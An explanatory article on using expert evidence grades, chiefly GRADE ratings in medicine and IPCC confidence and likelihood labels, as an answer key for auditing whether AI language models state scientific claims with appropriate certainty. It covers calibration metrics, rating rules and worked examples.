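# Evidence grades as a reference standard for auditing AI claims

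## Truth, support and confidence: what an audit would measure

An evidence grade is a label that an expert body attaches to a scientific statement to show how well the available studies support it. In medicine, users of the GRADE framework rate evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, attaches levels of confidence to its findings. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, groups chemicals and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Experts devised these labels for physicians, policymakers and regulators. Researchers have since begun to use them to check whether an AI language model presents a claim as better or worse supported than it is.

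Grades in medicine usually rest on a systematic review. The reviewers set their question and search rules in advance, look for every study that meets those rules, judge how trustworthy each one is, and combine the results where they can. All the studies that bear on one question and one outcome make up the body of evidence, which can be limited even when it includes an excellent trial.

The term "reference standard" comes from diagnostic testing, where it means the best available way of finding out who has a disease, such as a biopsy. Researchers score new tests against it even though it will be wrong about some patients. An auditor who marks a model's claims against evidence grades is using the grades in the same way, though it is an open question whether they are good enough for that.

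### Three questions about one assertion

When a model makes a claim, an auditor can ask whether it is true, how well the evidence supports it, and how sure the model is. Truth, support and confidence don't always go together, but people treat them as one thing in ordinary speech. This is mostly harmless, because well-supported claims tend to be true and sensible speakers are surer of them.

Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen, are a good example. In early randomised trials, heart attack survivors who took timolol or propranolol were less likely to die and had fewer repeat attacks. In the late 1990s, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of trials) estimated that beta-blockers reduced mortality by 23%. Guideline panels then recommended lifelong treatment for every survivor who could take the drugs (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, *Beta-Blocker Therapy After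 Acute Myocardial Infarction*, 2026).

Most of those trials came before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries with a catheter. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction* that patients in the old trials often had large areas of dead heart muscle, which can set off fatal rhythm disturbances that beta-blockers guard against. Prompt reopening of the artery now spares many patients that damage. A recent meta-analysis covered 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally. In the beta-blocker group, 8.1% died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% in the other group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events in the two groups, was 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.07.

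So an author who wrote around the year 2000 that long-term beta-blockers protect heart attack survivors had strong support, but was probably wrong about a patient treated today whose heart pumps normally, though the interval still includes a modest benefit. Cardiologists do not dispute the benefit when the heart pumps weakly, and in a pooled analysis of 1,885 patients with mildly reduced function, the drugs cut the rate of events by 25%.

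The evidence grades lagged behind the trials. Cosentino and colleagues report that in 2025 the American guideline panel gave level A, its top evidence rating, to starting a beta-blocker within a day of a heart attack in all patients who could take one. In 2023 the European panel had given level A only for patients with reduced heart function and level B for the rest. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, notes that the American panel acknowledged the first of the negative trials, which Jernberg had helped to run, but did not change its recommendation. Jernberg thinks the guidelines should now change for patients with normal heart function. However, the American level A covers starting the drug early, while the modern trials tested long-term treatment. An auditor who used that grade for the broader claim that beta-blockers help after a heart attack would be applying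 it to a claim the panel had not assessed.

Cases like this are not rare. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 medical reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, defining a reversal as a practice that randomised trials show to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. The resulting 13% does not measure how often strong evidence fails, because the denominator is published trials and some of the practices had become standard on weak evidence. Stroke guidelines, for instance, recommended compression stockings to prevent leg clots although trials in patients with acute stroke were lacking.

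Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, compiled 45,134 clinical claims and used 395 reversals from that list as examples of claims with strong support that turned out false. Nearly all of the reversals are graded "high", but some of those grades seem to reflect how entrenched the practice was more than how good the studies behind it were.

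### How sure the model is

Confidence needs more care than truth or support because a language model has more than one kind. It assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word it might produce next. It can also give a number when asked how sure it is. Its ordinary wording also sounds more or less certain, and that is the only signal of confidence most users see.

These can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the first two kinds in small models answering ten-option exam questions. Stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above the models' own probabilities for the same answers, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in GPT-4o and two Llama models, whose internal probabilities tended to be higher than their stated confidence.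 But those models had reasoned in writing first, and a model that has just written "the answer should be C" will give C a very high probability as its next word. The researchers acknowledge that this confounds the comparison.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of statements that are correct. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. The simplest summary subtracts accuracy from average confidence, so a positive result means overconfidence. Because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others, researchers also compute the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

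Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. In one of their tests, a model guesses the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current age, and then states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real chance. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92.0%. They were less confident when the task was harder, but the difference was far too small. Confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance in models trained to reason in writing before answering, against 0.48 in the others. If the pattern carries over to scientific claims, overconfidence should be worst on the obscure and contested ones. This is only a guess,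 because a question can be hard for a model even when the evidence is strong.

Models differ a great deal from one another. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 200 private four-option questions and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. The researchers stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this rests on a tie to three decimal places. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano are better evidence that accuracy and calibration can differ, since both got about 70% of the questions right but they scored 0.213 and 0.133. Models can also be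 underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on all four types of question.

In a September 2026 test reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six newer flagship models answer 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and got about 82% of them right. When Fable 5 stated 90% confidence or more, its confidence was within one percentage point of its accuracy if the folder held only the relevant documents, and about five points too high if the folder also held irrelevant ones.

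These numbers depend on how the answers are graded. On review, Sánchez found that the automatic grader had failed some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Each such error makes the model look more overconfident than it is. Under the first scoring, the models had stated confidence of 80% or more for 72% of the answers marked wrong. Under a provisional corrected scoring, the share fell to about half.

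*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when newer flagship models judge whether a text is faithful to its source, their stated confidence fits their own verdicts better than older models' confidence did. This is a weaker property than calibration, because a model's confidence can fit its verdict even when the verdict is wrong.

### Where right-or-wrong marking runs out

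Measuring calibration requires a key that marks each answer right or wrong. Ordinary factual benchmarks have one because they use questions with known answers, but no key exists where the evidence is thin. Suppose three small trials suggest that a supplement shortens colds. It may well do so, and a benchmark cannot mark a model down for asserting or denying it. Yet a model that asserts it flatly has misled the user.

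Claims like this make up much of medicine. Of the 45,134 claims that Tayebi Arasteh compiled, 30,568 were labelled neither true nor false. That count depends on the study's rules, which treated most findings from single trials as undetermined. The 14,566 claims that did get a verdict offer little reassurance. All but 642 came from one source, which supplied results that trials had reported, marked true, and an equal number with the direction of the result reversed, marked false.

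Marking free text is error-prone even when the truth is known. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *MCQA-Eval* that automatic markers are sometimes only 85% accurate on popular question sets. When they changed how close an answer had to be to the reference answer to count as correct, one method of estimating confidence went from the top of the ranking to the bottom. They propose using multiple-choice questions, because each option is already known to be right or wrong. This works well for trivia but doesn't help with the supplement claim, because nobody knows for certain whether it is true.

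An expert grade rates how well studies support a claim, which can be judged today even if nobody yet knows whether the claim is true. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, point out that calibration is especially hard to check in fields without an objective ground truth, and that climate scientists have already labelled thousands of statements by confidence. If a panel rates the evidence that a supplement shortens colds as low, a model that writes "a few small trials suggest a benefit" has matched the grade. A model that writes "it shortens colds" has overclaimed, even if a large trial later confirms the claim.

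An evidence grade differs from both the probability that a claim is true and a model's confidence. A model can be 95% sure, and correct, that the evidence for a claim is low-grade. An auditor who compared that 95% with the low grade and concluded that the model was overclaiming would have confused confidence in the grade with confidence in the claim. A safer approach is to ask the model for a grade directly, or to judge how certain its ordinary wording sounds, and to keep the two results separate.

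### Kappa and the concordance index

Two statistics recur in work on grades. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which of four labels experts had given each of a set of climate statements. It chose the experts' label for 48.7% of the statements, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Kappa is therefore (0.487 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.316, a little under a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

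They assumed that chance agreement is spread evenly over the four labels. The usual version of kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, which matters a great deal when the labels are lopsided. Two raters who each call 90% of claims "low" and the rest "high" would agree on 82% by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. Plain kappa also treats a disagreement between high and very low as no worse than one between high and moderate. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses.

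The concordance index measures how well confidence orders answers. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. If a model gives 90 and 70 to two correct answers, and 80 and 40 to two wrong ones, there are four pairs. Only the pair of 70 and 80 is in the wrong order, so the index is 0.75. A random ordering gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1. When there are only two outcomes, such as correct and incorrect, the index is also called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. When claims have grades instead, the pairs are made up of claims whose grades differ.

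The index does not measure the general level of confidence. Subtracting 20 points from all four numbers lowers average confidence from 70 to 50, which matches the model's 50% accuracy, but the index stays at 0.75. A model can therefore rank claims by support very well while overstating every one of them.

### What a usable reference standard needs

Evidence grades would have to meet five requirements before an auditor could rely on them as an answer key.

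Evidence grades can serve as a reference standard only if raters agree on them. The American and European heart panels drew on much the same older trials but labelled the evidence differently for patients without weak hearts. A model that matches one panel fails against the other, so the audit mostly measures the disagreement between the panels. Errors in the reference answers also distort comparisons between methods. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the correctness labels, the ranking of confidence methods changed.

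The grades also have to track something real, since panels could agree perfectly on a convention that had nothing to do with the world. If high grades mark more reliable findings, later studies should overturn those findings less often than poorly graded ones.

An auditor must also be able to match grades to claims in a model's output. This is difficult because a panel grades a single statement about one outcome in one group of patients, while a model's sentences are loosely worded and hedged. The beta-blocker label shows how easily a grade for one claim can be mistakenly applied to a similar one.

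The grades also have to cover the claims people ask about. Panels choose their topics for their own reasons, and they may not have reviewed a new supplement that someone asks about.

Finally, experts or machines must be able to produce many grades. Sánchez had only 41 questions and declined to rank the six models because most of the gaps between them were within sampling noise. Relaxing the other requirements makes it easy to get more grades. Tayebi Arasteh had 20,611 graded claims, but 19,870 came from an automatic database of single trials, which the study graded by ranking the trials against one another on a risk-of-bias score. Only 122 came from the US Preventive Services Task Force, the only source in the collection whose experts had used the whole range of grades.

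## How GRADE rates a body of medical evidence

GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Its developers came together informally in 2000, when medical organisations were confusing readers by using many different grading systems. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now use or endorse it. They include Cochrane, the international network that publishes systematic reviews of health care, so an auditor looking for expert grades of medical claims will mostly find GRADE ratings.

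GRADE guidance grew over two decades and became hard to follow. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) attributes this to the guidance being spread across many papers, some of them now out of date. Guyatt and other GRADE methodologists responded with Core GRADE, a seven-part *BMJ* series that sets out what a reviewer needs to compare one treatment with one alternative.

### One question, several grades

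Reviewers begin by specifying the population, intervention, comparator and outcome in their question. For example, they can grade the claim that, among people on flights of more than six hours, compression stockings reduce symptomless clots in the deep veins of the leg compared with no stockings, but they can't grade the general claim that "compression stockings work".

They then rate each outcome separately, even if all the results come from the same trials. The stockings are an example in the Cochrane handbook chapter *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024). In nine trials with 2,637 passengers, stockings cut the risk of symptomless clots by about 90%, and the certainty of this evidence is high. It is only moderate for clots in surface veins, because the confidence interval includes a small increase in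 risk. For swelling it is low, because the trials used an unvalidated measure and did not blind the assessment to who wore stockings. Nobody in the trials died or had a clot with symptoms or a clot in the lung, so there is no estimate for the outcomes that passengers fear most.

A model that writes "high-certainty evidence shows that stockings prevent dangerous clots on flights" has applied the grade for one outcome to a different one.

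### Choosing what the rating is about

Under the GRADE Working Group's definition, a rating expresses how sure raters are that a treatment's real effect is above or below a chosen threshold, or inside a chosen range. Raters therefore need a threshold before they can rate the evidence. The two thresholds in Core GRADE are the null, which is the point of no effect, and the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change patients would consider important.

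In *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters choose either the null or the minimal important difference as a threshold, pool the trial results and compare the pooled estimate with the threshold. Raters who choose the minimal important difference rate their certainty that the effect is important if the estimate is larger, or that the treatment has little or no effect if it is smaller. Raters who choose the null usually rate their certainty that some benefit or harm exists, unless the estimate is so close to zero that "little or no effect" is the more natural conclusion.

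The importance of an effect depends on absolute risk. A treatment that halves a risk might reduce it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%, and patients are unlikely to value the two equally. Deciding how large a change must be to matter is a value judgement. Review authors who would rather leave that judgement to a guideline panel can use the null (no effect) as their threshold.

### Where the rating starts

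Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. In Core GRADE, evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, because people who receive a treatment often differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully account for. Under the Australian NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, however, non-randomised trials also start at high, and only observational studies start at low.

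GRADE makes an exception for harms that rarely occur without the treatment. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a database study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy. Per 1,000 people, 1.64 were admitted to hospital for bleeding and 0.85 for a perforated bowel. Almost nobody suffers these events in a given month without the procedure, so the study needs no control group, and its evidence on these harms can be as good as evidence from a rigorous trial.

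### Reasons for rating down

Raters next look for problems in the five GRADE domains: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, publication bias and imprecision. A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level.

Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in the studies systematically skewed the results. In trials, typical flaws include staff being able to predict who would get the treatment, patients or doctors knowing who had received it, and missing outcome data. Raters class each study as low or high risk, but reviewers disagree about how many flaws make a study high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews that set the threshold at one, two and three flaws. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable.

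Raters then consider how much the high-risk studies contribute to the pooled result. If those studies carry more than roughly 55% to 65% of the weight, raters normally rate down by one level. Otherwise, they compare the results of the high-risk and low-risk studies. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days in the high-risk ones, so the reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not rate down. When the two sets agree, raters pool all the studies and do not rate down, because the flaws seem to have had little effect on the result. Evidence can therefore stay at high certainty even if many of the trials were flawed.

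Inconsistency is variation between study results that nobody can explain. Many reviewers judge it by I², the share of the variation that comes from real differences between studies and not from chance:

I² = (Q − df) / Q

Q is the sum of the squared distances between the studies' results and the pooled result, each weighted by the study's precision, and df is the number of studies minus one. Because of the weighting, I² rises as studies become more precise, even if their results don't change. Suppose two trials find that a drug reduces pain by 12 and 14 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. If each result has a margin of error of 4 millimetres, Q is about 0.5 and I² is zero (negative values count as zero). If the margin is 0.8 millimetres, Q is 12 and I² is 92%. In both cases the trials differ by two millimetres, a difference few patients would notice.

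Reviewers who rely too heavily on I² therefore rate down evidence even when the trials agree for practical purposes. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) advise them to look at the plotted results instead and check how far apart the estimates are, whether their confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Their example is a set of 13 trials of painkillers injected around the joint after knee replacement. I² is 95%, but 12 of the 13 trials favour the injections, so raters would not rate down the evidence that injections reduce pain at all. They would rate down the evidence for a reduction of at least 10 millimetres on the pain scale, because five trials found less than that and eight found that much or more. The pooled interval, about 9 to 20 millimetres, also crosses the 10-millimetre threshold, so a strict rater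 might take off another level for imprecision.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the available studies. The patients may be older or younger, the dose may differ, or the trials may have measured a laboratory value instead of an outcome that patients care about. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) advises against rating down for every difference, because the relative effects of treatments seldom vary much between groups of patients. It also gives a case where the mismatch was decisive. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The drugs then neutralised the new omicron variant poorly in the laboratory, and the WHO panel concluded that the old trials were only very indirect evidence for patients infected with it. The early beta-blocker trials are similarly indirect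 for patients whose arteries have been promptly reopened.

Publication bias arises when researchers, journals or sponsors leave unwelcome results unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Raters seldom have a regulator's files to compare with the published trials, so they look for indirect signs, such as a set of small industry-funded trials or a shortage of small studies with disappointing results. Core GRADE rates this domain as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected".

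### Imprecision and the threshold

Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. Raters judge it mainly by whether the 95% confidence interval crosses their threshold, so the same data can receive different grades depending on the threshold they choose.

In this invented example, a drug prevents infections after surgery. In randomised trials, 15% of untreated patients and 12% of treated patients get an infection, an absolute reduction of 3 percentage points with a confidence interval from 1 to 5. There are no problems in the other GRADE domains.

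| Threshold | Claim that raters assess | Does the interval cross it? | Certainty | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is some benefit | No | High | The drug has a benefit |
| 2 points | The benefit is important | Yes | Moderate | The drug likely has an important benefit |
| 4 points | There is little or no benefit | Yes | Moderate | The drug likely has little to no benefit |
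| 6 points | There is little or no benefit | No | High | The drug has little to no benefit |

The first and last rows both have high certainty, and their standard sentences are both correct, though they seem to contradict each other. The drug almost certainly prevents some infections, but almost certainly fewer than six per hundred patients. "High-certainty evidence on this drug" therefore means very little without the specific claim and threshold.

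Guyatt and colleagues use a meta-analysis in which corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. Raters would not rate down for imprecision if they asked only whether the drugs reduce deaths, or if they considered preventing 5 deaths per 1,000 important. They would rate down one level if they required at least 10. Two panels could therefore agree on every fact about the trials and still publish different grades, because they disagree about how many deaths a treatment must prevent for its effect to be important.

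If the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, raters usually take off two levels. In a review of patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a reduced dose of steroids was associated with 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the standard dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more. Even with no other problems, there is only low certainty that the reduced dose leads to an important reduction in deaths.

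An interval that stays clear of the threshold can still mislead if the trials are small. Early trials sometimes report spectacular effects that later ones fail to reproduce. So when a treatment seems to cut a risk by more than about 30% or 40%, raters also check whether the trials together enrolled enough patients. They compare the total with the optimal information size, the number that a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. With the usual error rates, a standard formula for the number in each group is:

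n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without treatment and p₂ is the risk with it. Raters take p₁ from the evidence, but they have to assume how much a modest effect would lower it, typically 20% or 25%. If 10% of untreated patients have the outcome, an assumed reduction of 25% gives a p₂ of 7.5% and requires about 4,000 patients in total. An assumed reduction of 30% requires only about 2,700, so a meta-analysis with 3,000 patients would be large enough if raters assumed 30% but not if they assumed 25%.

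In a meta-analysis comparing antimalarial regimens, the sample was too small assuming a 25% reduction, but would have been large enough assuming 30%. It is better to treat this concern as only just serious and to place the overall certainty near the top of its level. Many reviewers skip the size check, and others treat each domain as a simple yes or no. An answer key that records only the final label doesn't distinguish a case that just missed "high" from one that barely avoided "low".

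### Rating up, and judging the whole

Raters can also raise the grade of evidence from non-randomised studies. In Core GRADE, they consider adding one level if the treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels if it changes the risk by a factor of five, because hidden differences between groups rarely produce effects that large. The studies must already be sound and precise. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of babies who sleep on their fronts, whose odds of sudden infant death are about 4.5 times those of babies who sleep on their backs. This raises the evidence one level, from low to moderate. An unqualified statement that front sleeping raises the risk would still be slightly stronger than the grade allows, although few doctors would object to it.

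Raters may also add a level if larger doses go with larger effects, but this pattern can mislead them too. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

GRADE's developers do not want raters to add and subtract levels mechanically. On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, a reviewer asks Guyatt about a single small trial with few events. Its confidence interval ruled out the possibility of no effect, and the resulting grade seemed too high. Guyatt replies that ratings "should reflect the educated, thoughtful gestalts of the people making the ratings". He says the reviewer could take off two or even three levels because the sample was so small, or combine smaller concerns about bias and unpublished trials to justify a lower grade.

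In another answer, about a mortality result whose interval ran from a 25% reduction to a 13% increase, Guyatt leans towards rating the evidence down two levels for imprecision. But if it had already been rated down a level in another domain, he says one level might be enough, to avoid an unduly harsh rating of "very low". The number of levels taken off for imprecision can therefore depend on what final rating the raters think is right.

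A sceptic could fairly say that this lets experts decide first and find their reasons afterwards. The defence is that a fixed formula would sometimes give absurd results, and GRADE raters must at least publish their reasons, so others can challenge them. Either way, a grade is a structured expert judgement, not a measurement, which limits how closely we can expect independent raters to agree and how much of the work a machine could do by applying rules.

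### Core GRADE and the official version

Core GRADE is simpler than the wider method. It leaves out network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once. Guyatt and colleagues also dropped the further thresholds for moderate and large effects that other GRADE guidance includes, because users found them difficult and gained little from them. Raters need not consider rating down two levels for inconsistency. Core GRADE also omits one reason for rating up that the GRADE Working Group still lists: any remaining bias would probably have worked against the observed result, so the true effect may be even larger.

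The Working Group has not formally endorsed Core GRADE, and it discourages modified versions of its method in general. Its official source is the new GRADE Book, which has major changes based on decision thresholds, according to Cochrane (2025). The versions share the four levels and the five reasons for rating down, so they should often lead to the same grade. But grades from different years and organisations will not all follow the same rules, so an auditor should record the version along with the grade.

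### "Probably", "may" and "very uncertain"

GRADE's developers have assigned standard wording to each level. Reviewers state a high-certainty finding without a qualifier, for example that a treatment reduces infections. With moderate certainty, they write that it "likely" or "probably" reduces infections, and with low certainty, that it "may" reduce them. At very low certainty, they write that they are very uncertain about the effect.

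These words convey certainty, not the size of the effect. In another Cochrane example from Schünemann and colleagues, probiotics cut the share of under-fives who got diarrhoea while taking antibiotics from 22.3% to 8.9%. The reviewers wrote "probably decreases" despite this large effect because the trials had lost track of many children. For older children, the estimated fall was from 11.2% to 9%, but the interval included an increase, and the reviewers wrote "may decrease". On side effects, they wrote that there "may be little or no difference", which is a low-certainty statement that a hurried reader could take as reassurance.

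The wording also influences the grade. When raters cannot decide whether to take off one level or two for imprecision, Guyatt and colleagues suggest asking whether "likely" or "may" would give readers the right message. In the vasculitis case they thought "may" was right, which supported taking off two levels. This link between words and grades gives auditors a published convention for how sure a sentence should sound at each level, but not a way to score a model that uses other words.

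### Strength of recommendation

Guideline panels also recommend for or against a treatment. Under GRADE, a recommendation is either strong or conditional, which some panels call weak. Its strength depends on how clearly the benefits outweigh the harms and burdens, what patients value, and the certainty of the evidence. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty.

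High-certainty evidence does not always lead to a strong recommendation. If the invented infection drug caused severe nausea, a panel might recommend it only conditionally, because some patients would reasonably decide that a benefit of three points did not justify the nausea. An auditor who took the conditional recommendation as a sign of weak evidence would wrongly mark a model down for stating the benefit plainly.

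The opposite mistake is possible too. After omicron arrived, the panel had no trials of the covid antibodies in patients with the new variant, but it still made strong recommendations against the drugs because laboratory tests suggested that they were very unlikely to work.

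## How climate and cancer-hazard assessments assign confidence

GRADE raters treat the randomised trial as the best kind of study. Climate scientists cannot run one because they have no second planet to use as a control, and no ethics committee would let researchers give people a suspected carcinogen to see who develops cancer. Experts in both fields therefore have to weigh measurements, models, animal experiments and theory together, and have developed their own labels for the result.

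### Evidence, agreement and confidence

IPCC authors take labels such as "high confidence" from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). They also used it for the sixth assessment, and Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) still cite it in *Background material*, a briefing for an IPCC workshop. IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the seventh assessment's first draft on physical climate science for August to October. Unless the panel revises the guidance before the new reports are finished, "high confidence" should mean the same in them as in the last two assessments.

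Authors first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type (theory, measurements, models or expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good evidence point the same way. Authors then judge agreement as low, medium or high. Mastrandrea and colleagues don't define agreement further, and they already list consistency under evidence, so conflicting studies may count against a finding twice.

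Authors use these two judgements to choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so two teams could both find medium evidence and high agreement, assign different confidence levels, and both follow the guidance. GRADE raters, by contrast, begin at a set level and have to name a reason for each step down.

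Authors don't always assign a confidence level. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report just those two judgements. They may do the same when only one of the two is strong. In the *Summary for Policymakers* of the sixth assessment's volume on physical science, for example, Allan, Arias and colleagues report "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that humans have influenced Antarctic ice loss. Mastrandrea and colleagues also want authors to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern, which is one reason "very low" is so rare in the reports.

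At the other extreme, authors can state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts. Allan and colleagues give no confidence level when they call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Software that collected only sentences with a confidence label would miss some of the best-supported claims in climate science.

### Likelihood

When authors can estimate a probability from statistics, models or a structured survey of experts, they can use a likelihood term instead of or alongside a confidence level.

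| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC reports sometimes add finer terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is "likely" as well as "very likely". If a model gives a 95% probability to an outcome the IPCC calls "likely", its figure therefore doesn't contradict the IPCC, but it is more specific than the label supports.

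The IPCC's confidence levels have no assigned probabilities. Guidance for the 2007 assessment gave them odds, such as about 8 in 10 for "high", but later guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues tells authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. An auditor who converts "high confidence" to 80% is using a rule the IPCC has dropped.

A coin toss illustrates the difference. If someone has tested a coin thousands of times and found it fair, heads is about as likely as not, and confidence in that statement is very high. If nobody has tested the coin, a person might still guess 50%, but with very little evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to express this ignorance.

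### A finding with both labels

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at that level. The IPCC's sixth assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one.

The likelihood term expresses a probability. In the chapter on climate sensitivity, the IPCC explains that a "very likely" range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A very likely range of 2°C to 5°C therefore means there is about a 5% chance that climate sensitivity is below 2°C and about a 5% chance that it is above 5°C.

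The confidence levels show how much to trust those two figures, which the likelihood term alone does not. They reflect a judgment that several lines of evidence, including temperature records and traces of ancient climates, together support the lower limit better than the upper one. The 5% chance of more than 5°C is therefore less certain than the 5% chance of less than 2°C, and new research is more likely to change it.

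If a model writes "doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2°C to 5°C of warming", it states the likelihood correctly but omits the weaker support for the upper limit. Writing "scientists have ruled out more than 5°C" would overstate the finding in two ways, by excluding a 5% chance of greater warming and by treating the upper limit as settled.

The assessment also gives different labels to narrower and broader claims about climate sensitivity. It calls 2.5°C to 4°C the "likely" range and describes a sensitivity above 1.5°C as "virtually certain". As with GRADE thresholds, a broader claim can get a stronger label from the same evidence, so an auditor must keep each claim's exact wording with its label.

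Under the guidance, authors may omit the confidence level of a probabilistic finding when confidence is high or very high, so a bare "very likely" should imply at least high confidence. It is less clear whether authors from different disciplines understand the terms in the same way, which Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues investigated in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*.

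Many sentences are harder to parse than the one on climate sensitivity. Allan and colleagues write that it is virtually certain that hot extremes have become more frequent and intense over most land regions since the 1950s, and add "high confidence" that human-induced climate change is the main cause. The first label applies to the trend and the second to its cause. In another sentence, they call it "likely" that rain and snowfall over land have increased since 1950, add that the increase has been faster since the 1980s, and end with "medium confidence" in brackets. That label could apply to the faster increase alone or to the whole sentence.

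They also report low confidence in long-term trends in how often tropical cyclones of all strengths occur. This finding gives no direction, so it means that the evidence cannot establish a trend, rather than that weak evidence points to an increase. An AI model's claim that there is no trend would overstate the evidence just as much as a claim that cyclones are becoming more common.

### How IPCC authors reach a label

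According to Skea and colleagues, the IPCC's elected scientific leaders select 10 to 20 authors for each chapter from candidates nominated mostly by governments. The authors meet four times, for a week each time, and write successive drafts. The lead authors are responsible for the confidence statements.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that authors may stay too close to the conclusions of earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down how uncertain they think a finding is before the group discusses it, and that teams consider formal methods of collecting expert opinion. These steps are optional, and a reader can't tell from the label "medium confidence" whether the authors reached that view independently or deferred to the most senior person among them.

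Outside experts then comment on the first full draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. For the sixth assessment's volume on cutting emissions, authors received about 22,000 comments on the first draft and 32,000 on the second. Authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes both the comments and the answers. Two or three review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered the comments.

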